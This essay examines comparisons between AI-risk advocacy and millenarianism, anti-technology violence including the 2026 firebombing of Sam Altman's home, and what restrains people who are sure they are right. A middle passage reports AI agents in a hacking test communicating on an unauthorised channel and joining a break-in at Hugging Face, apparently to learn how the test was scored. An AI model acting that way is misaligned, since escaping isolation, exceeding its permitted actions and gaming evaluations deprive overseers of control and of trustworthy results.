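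In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, a conversation transcript published by Truthdig, Torres argues that AI enthusiasts and "doomers" imagine the same future of digital immortality and space colonies, and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody first. Torres also told Religion News Service (2026) that the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, resembles the Rapture, and that freezing one's body offers a possible resurrection.

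Gebru was more interested in where these ideas came from and whom they harm now. In a paper summarised by Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, she and Torres trace the whole bundle back through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that talk of extinction helps AI companies evade responsibility for damage they have already done.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan concedes that the people the acronym groups together do share some beliefs. Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen disagree fiercely about AI, but both assume that it will help decide humanity's future and that our descendants ought to settle the stars, much as a medieval peasant might notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when an effective altruist can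 worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, also calls AI risk a "millenarian apocalypse cult". As evidence, he quotes Wikipedia's description of millenarianism and adds his own explanations in brackets. For example, where the description mentions dramatic events that alone can change the world, he adds AI bans and air strikes on data centres. The comparison fails at the new, purified world in which believers are rewarded, which he identifies as "AI bans". A world without advanced AI would be much like the world of 2015, which nobody at the time considered purified or a reward for believers.

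Alan Jacobs, an essayist who annotated Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complained that shouting "you're in a cult" does not answer the question of whether it will.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the surveillance company Palantir, went further than any of them. In 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ whose rise marks the start of the end times. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports his argument that the Antichrist will gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from one of St Paul's letters. Thiel thinks the Antichrist of this century will be a Luddite who wants to stop all science. He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires"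 because he thinks they want a world government to stop science.

Thiel later published this argument in the religious magazine *First Things*. Fortune (2026) remarked that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel.

Thiel's fear of a world state is not foolish. Bostrom's "freedom tags" would be very useful to a tyrant, and a ruler who wanted to introduce them would probably talk a great deal about extinction. But people who warn of extinction don't necessarily want a tyrant, just as a doctor who warns of an epidemic doesn't necessarily want a curfew. Bostrom, for example, described the Panopticon in which everyone would wear these tags but did not recommend it.

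Almost anyone who thinks the stakes are very high can expect to be accused of apocalyptic thinking by someone worried about something else, and these critics would accuse one another. Gebru and Torres list both Andreessen and Thiel among the believers, and for a while Andreessen's Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList", according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, which Thiel would presumably see as the Antichrist's work. Torres has also written, in a passage Brennan quotes, that if technology keeps developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". That belief is apocalyptic too, and Thiel's is literally so.

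### Applying the same tests to both sides

Three of the tests below are Cohn's. The other two concern traits common in the movements he and others have studied: belief in a chosen group and the habit of explaining away failed predictions.

| | People who warn of an AI catastrophe | People who expect an AI paradise |
|---|---|---|
| The change is imminent | Yes, for most | Yes |
| The stakes are total | Yes | Yes, for Kurzweil and Moravec |
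| An elect understands and will benefit | Half | Hardly |
| Salvation is coming | Some | Yes |
| Failed predictions change nothing | Unclear | Unclear |

Both groups expect the change soon. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) quotes a documentary trailer in which someone mentions people working on AI risk who "don't expect their children to make it to high school". Brennan says that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it very soon, and that the models they build generally predict it long before 2100.

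Extinction and the end of death are both as total as a prediction can be. Andreessen starts with more modest hopes, for better medicine and a tutor for every child, but he describes the tutor as giving "the machine version of infinite love" and ends with an economy spiralling towards "a material utopia".

In the movements Cohn described, the faithful believed they knew what was coming and expected to be the ones who enjoyed it. Many AI risk advocates believe they understand the danger better than most people, but they do not expect this to save them, because an AI that killed everybody would kill them too. Andreessen suggested that their reward would be recognition that they had been right all along. They are unlikely to get it, because nobody would survive the disaster to give it, and many people would conclude that there had never been any danger if the advocates prevented it.

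Advocates differ most in whether they promise salvation. Someone who campaigns for a permanent halt to AI hopes that life will go on more or less as it is, which is not what medieval prophets preached. Some of the people building AI, however, warn of catastrophe and promise wonders in the same essay. Gebru and Torres are right about them. For anyone who thinks that humanity must either die or become immortal within a few decades, AI has the place that the Last Judgment has for a Christian. Berlin's worry about the omelette, that people will justify any sacrifice for a perfect society, applies fully to such a person, because he has a paradise to gain as well as a disaster to prevent.

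Failed predictions are the hardest test to apply. The American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of people that Christ would return on 22 October 1844. When nothing happened, some decided that Miller had the date right but the event had taken place in heaven. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru asks whether Yudkowsky hadn't once expected the singularity in 2023. Torres answers that this was a long time ago, and that in the early 2000s Yudkowsky began to fear the singularity might destroy humanity. He changed his view about twenty years before 2023, so he wasn't rescuing a prophecy that had already failed, though a critic could say that he kept the singularity and changed only its expected outcome.

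Many advocates now give probabilities. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* reports that Amodei told an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Miller's followers did not give odds, and a man who says 25 per cent admits that he is probably worrying too much. But a single outcome can't prove such an estimate wrong. If all goes well, he can point out that he gave that a 75 per cent chance.

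### What the resemblance can't settle

Neither the origin of a belief nor its form shows that it is false. A man might be afraid of floods because his grandmother read him the story of Noah every night. We could learn a lot about him from this, but to find out whether his house will flood we would have to look at the river. Similarly, talk of nuclear war in the 1950s was full of biblical language, but it was about bombs that existed.

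People have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, so it is fair to ask the next person who predicts it for good evidence. But that record doesn't justify refusing to look at the evidence, since it would be the same the day before a correct prediction came true. According to an essay in The Immanent Frame (2026), a forum on religion and secular life, "secular religion" should be "not a gotcha but a guidepost". If AI risk advocates resemble millenarians in some ways, that is a reason to check whether they also tend to regard doubters as wicked.

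Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis of AI risk was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. These were better questions than whether AI risk advocacy was a cult, and in 2023 he could reasonably complain about the answers. But he also made claims of his own, including that AI "doesn't have goals" and that people control it.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how the test was scored.

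This incident is evidence for what AI risk advocates had been saying for years, that an AI system may pursue a goal in ways its makers did not intend and may get past the barriers around it. It is also evidence against Andreessen's claim about control. It does not show that such a system would kill people or that nobody could stop it, and working out how a test is scored is very different from wanting to rule the world. People who think the incident matters less can argue from METR's findings, whereas critics of Miller's reading of the Book of Daniel had no comparable findings to use.

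Some advocates also hold beliefs that evidence could change. Brennan describes Yudkowsky's view as a claim about what people can do with their current understanding of AI, so a reliable method of controlling it should reassure him. In 2026, Amodei came to support slowing down, partly because of what OpenAI's agents had done. But advocates can always set the standard of proof for "safe" so high that no experiment would meet it. Advocates who say in advance which result would satisfy them deserve more trust.

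In an essay at the beginning of 2026, Amodei himself warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, quotes Amodei's wish for a discussion that would be "sober, fact-based, and well equipped to survive changing tides", but also lists Anthropic's own warning about "humans losing control over AI systems" among the industry's apocalyptic messages. Amodei can't expect everyone who hears a warning of extinction to stay sober, even if the warning itself is.

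### Should believers logically use force?

In April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman's house, the journalist Jordan Schachtel asked in The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* how people who really expect extinction can be content to write opinion pieces. He pointed out that many of them are utilitarians, for whom a larger harm justifies a more extreme response, and asked what they think people should do if petitions fail and the companies carry on. He concluded that they have built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action", and that none of the prominent ones had answered him.

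Campaigners condemned the attack at once. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Stop AI, a more confrontational group, said that it "seeks to protect human life". Schachtel accepts that they were sincere, but he is right that a condemnation is not an argument. Someone who feels trapped by the logic needs to know which step is wrong.

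One mistake in the argument for violence is assuming that it would work. Anyone who takes the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally must conclude that stopping one company saves nobody, because another company will build it instead. An attack would also make everyone who shares the attacker's fears look dangerous, so governments might become less willing to listen to them. A utilitarian has to count these effects, and larger stakes can't justify an attack that is more likely to do harm than good.

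But this answer depends on the facts, and somebody may one day think he has found an attack that would work. Some researchers have discussed a "pivotal act" that was supposed to be such an attack. In such cases, people need a reason to refrain that doesn't depend on their own estimate of success.

Yudkowsky's old rule against murder, which rests on distrust of human judgment, is one such reason. Brennan makes a similar point about "getting off the crazy train", effective altruists' term for refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. A person who believes a genocide is justified is far more likely to be wrong than right. Brennan admits that nobody has found a principled place to stop. Most people's morality works this way, though Schachtel could call it an evasion. Millions of Americans believe that abortion kills a child, and hardly any of them have ever attacked a clinic.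 We don't usually conclude that the rest are lying about their beliefs or haven't thought them through.

Yudkowsky does support the use of force by governments. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an international agreement to shut down large AI projects and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Andreessen and others took this as proof of fanaticism. Brennan replies that political leaders have made such calculations about war since 1945, and that Torres's moratorium would also need some threat of force behind it, as laws against drunk driving ultimately do.

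A treaty is still coercion by Berlin's definition, and bombing a nuclear power's data centre could start a war that killed millions of people. Anyone who proposes such measures owes the public a very good argument, and has to make it openly. Legislators can reject the proposal and later governments can withdraw from any resulting treaty, whereas Altman's neighbours had no such protection from a man with a bottle of burning kerosene.

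So advocates do have an answer for what people should do if persuasion fails, which is that they should keep trying to persuade. If advocates are right about AI, everyone may die while they keep to this rule. That is terrible to accept, though most pacifists have had to accept something like it.

Schachtel's argument could encourage violence, a risk he doesn't mention. He tells frightened people that their beliefs logically require violence, while PauseAI tells them that it is wrong. He means this as a reason to give up the beliefs, but a few people have kept them and used force.

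## Has fear of technological catastrophe led people to violence?

A small number of people have attacked scientists, companies and power lines because they feared what technology was doing to the world. They wrote more often about lost freedom, surveillance, war or damage to nature, and few wrote about extinction. Many held some form of anti-technology extremism, the view that modern technology is an existential threat and that people must destroy it, by violence if necessary. This view is not shared by someone who fears AI and campaigns for a law against it, and probably not by someone who shoots at a politician's house because of a planning dispute.

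The quality of the evidence about these attackers varies widely. One pleaded guilty and left thousands of pages of writing, while others are known only from anonymous online statements or from charges they deny.

### Kaczynski's argument

Theodore Kaczynski (1942–2023), the Unabomber, was a mathematician who gave up a post at Berkeley in 1969 and moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and his arrest in 1996, his bombs killed three people and injured 23. The dead were the owner of a computer shop, an advertising executive and a lobbyist for the timber industry. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his long essay *Industrial Society and Its Future*. The *Washington Post* printed it. His brother recognised the ideas and went to the FBI.

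Kaczynski argued that people need to struggle for goals that matter to them and to achieve some of those goals by their own efforts. In his view, industrial society feeds people with little effort on their part and leaves the important decisions to large organisations. He thought nobody could reform it, because each new technology looks like a gain at first and only later becomes compulsory. The first cars, for example, gave people an extra way to travel, but cities then spread out until many people could not get to work without a car. He expected that people would likewise let intelligent machines make more and more decisions, until society was too complicated for anyone to switch the machines off.

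Kaczynski concluded that revolutionaries should bring the whole system down. He admitted that this would cause great suffering, but argued that a later collapse would do even more harm because the system would be bigger. He compared two disasters without allowing for the chance that he was wrong about either. He was as sure of himself as any Jacobin, but Talmon's political messianism fits him badly because he did not expect a perfect society afterwards. "Our goal is only to destroy the existing form of society," he wrote.

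In the essay, Kaczynski wrote as if he were acting for humanity and said "we've had to kill people" to get the message noticed. But in journal entries from the 1970s, which prosecutors later quoted, he wrote that he wanted personal revenge and did not claim to be an altruist. The journals are probably better evidence of why he started, since he had no reason to make himself look worse in private. A court-appointed psychiatrist diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia, a diagnosis he rejected. He pleaded guilty in 1998 after a long fight to stop his lawyers from presenting him as mentally ill.

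Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage about intelligent machines in a book by Ray Kurzweil and learned only afterwards that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous. But he thought the passage had some merit, and he shared Kaczynski's fear about machines. He responded by publishing an essay in *Wired* in 2000 that urged scientists to give up certain kinds of research.

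### Eco-extremists and saboteurs

A Mexican network called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild began in 2011 by borrowing ideas from Kaczynski. It soon dropped his hope of bringing down industrial society and expressed contempt for human beings, so it can hardly have believed it was saving them. In *War Against Technology* (2026), Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, attributes to it the killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 and a parcel bomb sent to the head of Codelco, a Chilean mining company, in 2017. He adds that the network claimed 48 attacks before it faded. Its claims are weak evidence, though, because in 2017 it also claimed the murder of a young woman at a university in Mexico City, and a court later convicted her boyfriend.

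European anarchists have mostly attacked property. Lubrano describes a long series of incidents. The reasons given for them below come from statements that people published or sent to the press afterwards.

| Target | Effect | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply, Grenoble, 2022 | Power cut for thousands of people | Two chip companies' part in "enslavement" and policing |
| High-speed railways, Paris Olympics, 2024 | About 800,000 passengers affected | Nationalism and mass policing |
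| Substation and pylons, Cannes, 2025 | About 160,000 homes affected | The film festival and local technology factories |
| Data centre site, Meudon, 2025 | Arson at an AI campus | Surveillance, border control and the war in Gaza |
| Power cables, Berlin, January 2026 | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses cut off | Fossil fuels and the power that AI uses |

The Vulkangruppe, which claimed the Berlin attack, has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011. In 2024 it stopped production for several days at Tesla's factory near the city. It said it carried out the Berlin attack to protect the Earth and those who live on it. This is a claim to be saving others, presumably including the 45,000 households that lost their electricity in January, though nobody had asked them.

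These saboteurs have seldom hurt anyone. In 2012, however, the Informal Anarchist Federation wounded the head of an Italian nuclear engineering company. On 3 April 2026, police in Rome arrested a 26-year-old man whom they accuse of preparing attacks inspired by Kaczynski. He allegedly ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, where he called for the destruction of technological society. Hardly any of those followers can have carried out attacks, because the police would have noticed.

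The far right has attacked technology too. Lubrano mentions eco-fascists, who combine racism with a cult of nature, and attacks on mobile phone masts in Canada, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands.

Three nights after the arrest in Rome, an Indianapolis councillor named Ron Gibson woke to find somebody had fired 13 rounds into his home. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". According to *Beyond Misuse*, an article in a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, Gibson had supported a data centre project in his district. When the article appeared, no court had established what happened. The note's writer did not mention saving anyone, and if the note is what it seems, the motive was a local grievance, perhaps about noise, electricity bills or not being listened to.

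### Two cases closer to the AI safety movement

The Zizians, as outsiders call them, are a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, who moved to the San Francisco area in the 2010s hoping to work on AI safety and later fell out with the organisations there. Six deaths have been linked to the group. In November 2022 a landlord in Vallejo, California, was badly wounded in an attack that prosecutors blamed on his tenants, and he shot one of them dead. Some weeks later an unknown person in Pennsylvania killed the parents of a woman associated with the group. In January 2025 the landlord, who was expected to testify about the attack, was killed. Three days later a US Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shoot-out at a traffic stop in Vermont. Prosecutors have charged associates of the group over the landlord's death and the shoot-out.

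Two of the six dead were Zizians, and none of the other four worked on AI. The group feared AI, but its members were also militant vegans who believed that a person should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences, because giving in invites more threats. If the allegations are true, this last belief explains a fight with a landlord better than fear of extinction does. The six deaths are evidence that fear of AI leads to violence only if that fear contributed to them.

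OpenAI's case is a clearer example of that fear, though nobody was hurt. In November 2025 the company told staff at its San Francisco offices to stay indoors because it had heard that a man formerly associated with Stop AI had expressed an interest in harming its employees. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member who refused to give him money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. It had expelled him and told the police that he might be a danger to people working on AI. His intentions are known only from other people's accounts. If those accounts are correct, he was afraid of extinction and had lost patience with persuasion.

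### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The American authorities say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026 he threw a firebomb at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and the statement reports no injuries.

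Officers also found a three-part document, which the FBI believes he wrote and which he seems to have emailed to people at his former college the same day. The first part, "Your Last Warning", states that its author had killed or attempted to kill Altman, and lists names and addresses of people who run or invest in AI companies. The author writes that if he is going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example". The second part is about "our impending extinction" and the danger of AI. The third is a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself".

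If Moreno-Gama wrote this, he gave the threat of extinction as his motive and thought he had a duty to act on it. Prosecutors say the document asked others to join him, so he does not seem to have thought that he alone could prevent the catastrophe. Lubrano connects the line about leading by example with "propaganda of the deed", an old anarchist term for an attack meant to inspire more attacks. The success of such an attack depends heavily on how other people respond.

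Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The law's definition of a firearm includes incendiary devices. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

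California's prosecutors went further and filed eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain detained*. The suspect pleaded not guilty to all of them on 5 May.

His lawyers have mostly argued about his state of mind and the seriousness of the charges. At his first state court appearance, his public defender said that he was autistic and had been in a mental health crisis (AP, 2026). She called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At a bail hearing in May, she described him as a young man with no criminal record who had gone to community college and worked in a pizzeria until his mental health declined. She said he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and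 had symptoms of psychosis.

The prosecutor answered that Moreno-Gama had planned the attack for weeks, and that it was "frankly luck" that nobody had died. She also complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The judge accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody, reasoning that anyone who threw a firebomb at a house, "no matter how incompetently", was a danger to the public.

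In June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that they thought she might have helped him. The call is very weak evidence of a conspiracy, and she may have had nothing to do with the attack.

At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which suspends a prosecution so that the defendant can be treated, but the defence was not yet requesting it. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) gives 19 August as the date of his preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence justifies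 a trial. No court had yet decided whether he committed the crimes or how ill he was.

Psychosis and fear of AI can both be part of the explanation. A psychotic person's fears usually draw on ideas around them, and in 2026 a frightened young man could easily find warnings of extinction from AI. Weeks of planning don't rule out psychosis. But if his lawyer is right, we can learn less from his case about how a healthy person might reason from the risk of extinction to murder. It would be a mistake to treat his actions as the logical conclusion of those warnings.

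Some commentators have presented him as part of PauseAI. PauseAI says that he posted 34 messages on its server, which anyone can join, and had no other involvement. Even if that is right, the number of messages matters less than what he wrote and how people replied. A lonely person who joins a server to talk about his fears may meet people who calm him down or make him worse.

### How small the numbers are

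Nobody knows how many attacks on technology there have been. In a second article, *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) notes that there is no comprehensive global database and that existing ones file many cases under other headings, often classing even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* says that debates about terrorism and AI have focused more on how extremists might use AI than on AI as a target.

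Lubrano nevertheless describes a quiet escalation over the past fifteen years. He may be right, and the list of sabotage incidents is long enough to take seriously. But without a consistent count, it is hard to distinguish a rise in attacks from a rise in attention to them. After the attack on Altman, journalists and scholars had a reason to connect incidents they might have reported separately a year earlier.

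Small numbers also vary by chance. Suppose attacks on people who work in AI happened at random in some country, at an average of one a year. About 26% of years would have two or more. If the true rate then doubled, about 41% of years would still have one or none. Several attacks in one April, or a quiet year afterwards, are therefore poor evidence that the true rate has changed.

Even the better-known kinds of terrorism involve few incidents. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) attributed six incidents, 8 per cent of the total, to militant Islamism, the second most common motive. That implies fewer than a hundred incidents altogether. In Europe, Lubrano cites Europol figures in which left-wing and anarchist groups account for 36 per cent of terrorist attacks in 2025, but these attacks seldom cause casualties and only some concern technology. He considers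 violence against technology far less deadly than jihadist or right-wing terrorism.

None of the attacks described above that targeted AI companies or data centres killed anyone. That is reassuring, but less so as a guide to future attacks, because the prosecutor in San Francisco may be right about the role of luck.

In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, an October analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, McCabe (2026) compares the record of anti-AI violence so far with the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. The comparison is useful because the record is too short to extrapolate from. A cause usually has attackers who know of one another and act for the same reason, but the people in these cases have so far had little in common. The saboteurs in Meudon wrote about Gaza, the gunman in Indianapolis apparently cared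 about a building project, and the suspect in Rome admired a man arrested in 1996.

### Did the warnings cause the attack?

After the attack on Altman's home, officials at the White House and at OpenAI blamed "doomers". The extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams also thinks apocalyptic language is dangerous, but holds AI companies partly responsible because they use it too. OpenAI's officials were in an awkward position because Altman had signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

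The charge has some merit, because a person who believes that a few named companies will kill his family within years thinks he has little time and knows whom to blame. Lubrano, who is much more sympathetic to the campaigners, also lists "a pervasive sense of apocalyptic urgency" among the marks of anti-technology extremism. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama uses the word "extinction", which is the campaigners' favourite term.

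Millions of people have heard warnings of technological catastrophe, but only one or two are accused of planning violence because of them, so the warnings can't be enough by themselves to cause it. They might still double a tiny risk, and nobody could detect this from so few cases. The other attackers acted for other reasons, since a person can burn a cable over surveillance or shoot at a house over a data centre without expecting the world to end.

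Talk that celebrates killing may have influenced Moreno-Gama more than warnings about AI did. Months before the attack, he had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives in a podcast interview, a reference to Luigi Mangione. Prosecutors accuse Mangione of murdering the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024, and some people online treat him as a saint. That killing was not linked to a fear of human extinction. Moreno-Gama may have taken his fear from people who warn about AI, but he seems to have taken the idea of shooting company heads from people who celebrate the UnitedHealthcare killing. Some of them welcomed his attack too, and Lubrano quotes one who thought it "should be a nightly occurrence". This fits the survey of 40 countries in which readiness to excuse violence predicted violent intentions much better than commitment to a cause did.

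Abrams's advice to use less apocalyptic language is easiest to follow for people who exaggerate. A company that talks about the end of the world to make its product sound powerful could stop. The advice is harder to follow for someone like Yudkowsky, who means his warnings literally. If he called the danger moderate, he would mislead the public about what he believes, and if he is right, the public badly needs to know. But he can avoid describing particular people as murderers, and he can explain each time why attacking them would be wrong and would not help.

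Lubrano warns governments against the opposite mistake, treating peaceful critics of technology as a security threat. Most of these critics worry about jobs, privacy, the environment or extinction and express this legally, and most opposition to data centres has been peaceful too. If officials dismiss or repress them, he argues, extremists will be able to say that the system never listens. He offers no measurements showing that repression has this effect, and some governments have crushed protest movements without producing terrorists. But his advice doesn't depend much on this prediction, because people who have done nothing violent are entitled to be left alone even if watching them would do no harm.

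The police also have a practical reason to stay on good terms with campaigners. In November 2025, members of Stop AI heard one of their own renounce nonviolence and reported him. They might have hesitated if they had expected the police to treat all of them as suspects.

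## What restrains people who are sure they are right?

Stop AI's ban on violence did not restrain the member who reportedly renounced it, but the police could look into him whether or not he agreed. Much the same seems to be true of people with more power. Their own principles and their colleagues' objections help somewhat, but someone they cannot overrule or dismiss is more likely to stop them.

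### Rules made in advance

A person can decide while calm that he will never do certain things, and then refuse to reconsider when a good reason turns up. Yudkowsky's rules against murder and seizing power work this way, and Karnofsky's warning about maximisation is an argument for having such rules.

Experiments on binding oneself mostly concern money and bad habits. In one, published in 2010, the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman arranged for a bank in the Philippines to offer smokers a savings account. A smoker paid in money for six months and lost all of it if a urine test then found nicotine. Only 11 per cent of the smokers offered the account accepted, but everyone offered it, taken together, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who were not. A surprise test at twelve months found a similar difference.

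The effect was modest but it lasted. However, the smokers had a bank to hold their money, while someone who privately resolves never to hurt anyone has to enforce that rule himself. In May 1791 Robespierre urged the assembly to abolish the death penalty, which he considered unjust and a poor deterrent. Eighteen months later he told the Convention that he still abhorred it, but that Louis XVI had to die so that the country could live. He could tell himself that he had kept his rule and merely found an exception. A rule against "murder" is especially easy to get round, and leaves more room for interpretation than "never kill a prisoner", because murder means wrongful killing and the believer thinks his killing is right.

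### Doubting one's own morality

A convinced person might also hold back because his moral theory could be wrong. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that people should treat such doubts much as they treat doubts about facts, by weighting each moral view by how likely it is to be true.

Suppose a man could kill one innocent person to save five. He is 80 per cent sure that only the number of lives matters, which would make the killing a net gain of four lives. He gives the other 20 per cent to the view that killing an innocent person is a grave wrong, which he counts as equal to losing twenty lives. The expected value of the killing is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20, or −0.8 lives, so he should hold back even though he is fairly sure that the killing would be right.

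Suppose the killing would save all 8 billion people alive. The first term becomes 6.4 billion and the second is still −4, so the caution disappears when he thinks he is saving the world. He could treat the ban on killing as absolute, but then it would outweigh everything else even if he gave it only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and so would any other absolute view that he couldn't completely rule out. He also made up the figure of twenty lives, and could lower it if he were impatient to act.

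### Training people to doubt themselves

There is better evidence for training people to judge their own confidence. When a well-calibrated person calls things 80 per cent likely, about 80 per cent of them happen. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock studied such training in a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, with questions such as whether a particular leader would lose office by a certain date. In its simplest form, the score was the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and lower scores were better. Someone who gave an event an 80 per cent chance scored 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it did not. Less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent, depending on the year, and the benefit lasted through that year's tournament.

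Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that one session with a computer game about common biases, such as looking only for evidence that confirms a guess, cut biased answers by about a third. The reduction was still about a quarter at least two months later.

These are respectable results for an hour's work, but none of the experiments measured whether people became less willing to coerce others. An experiment on political opinions suggests they might not. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that people who had to explain step by step how a policy would work realised they understood it less well than they had thought, and took more moderate positions. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiment three times, people again admitted they understood less, but their positions did not become more moderate.

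Calibration training can only restrain people who are willing to take it, and even they can pass every test without learning whether they are right that only they can save the world. Nobody has a track record at preventing extinction, and a good record of predicting elections may only make them surer of themselves.

### Colleagues who object

Colleagues can tell a leader what he has missed, and they can also show one another that they can refuse. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiments, an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 26 out of 40 continued to the highest level. In a later version, two actors posing as fellow participants openly refused to go on and left their posts, and only 4 out of 40 real participants continued to the end.

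Groups often punish members who misbehave. Decety and colleagues describe a "black sheep effect", in which people judge a member of their own group more harshly than an outsider for the same misbehavior, particularly when they feel the group's reputation is at risk.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

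Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, the organisation it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the three wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said they feared that the way the company talked about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

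OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have to dismiss even a well-meaning employee who gives away secrets. But an evaluator may need the very information that a company considers most sensitive. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, staff who don't know where the three went wrong may decide that it is safer to say nothing to evaluators.

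In an earlier case, Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, OpenAI fired two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaks: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Objectors at the top had fared no better. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

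### Courts and elections

A court or an electorate can force someone who is sure he is right to persuade people who do not already agree with him. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills because he believed a strike would endanger the soldiers fighting in Korea. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so, and he returned the mills the same day.

The same court had failed badly eight years earlier, in a case that shows how little a court can restrain officials who decide what evidence it sees. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, accepting the army's claim that it was a military necessity. Researchers discovered only in the 1980s that government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that contradicted the army.

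It is easier to postpone elections than to corrupt them, as the Jacobins found when they put off the constitution of 1793. But the Convention could still check them, because it had to renew the Committee of Public Safety's mandate every month. It did so for a year because most deputies feared the Republic's enemies, the Committee, or both. They turned on Robespierre when they feared him more than the consequences of removing him.

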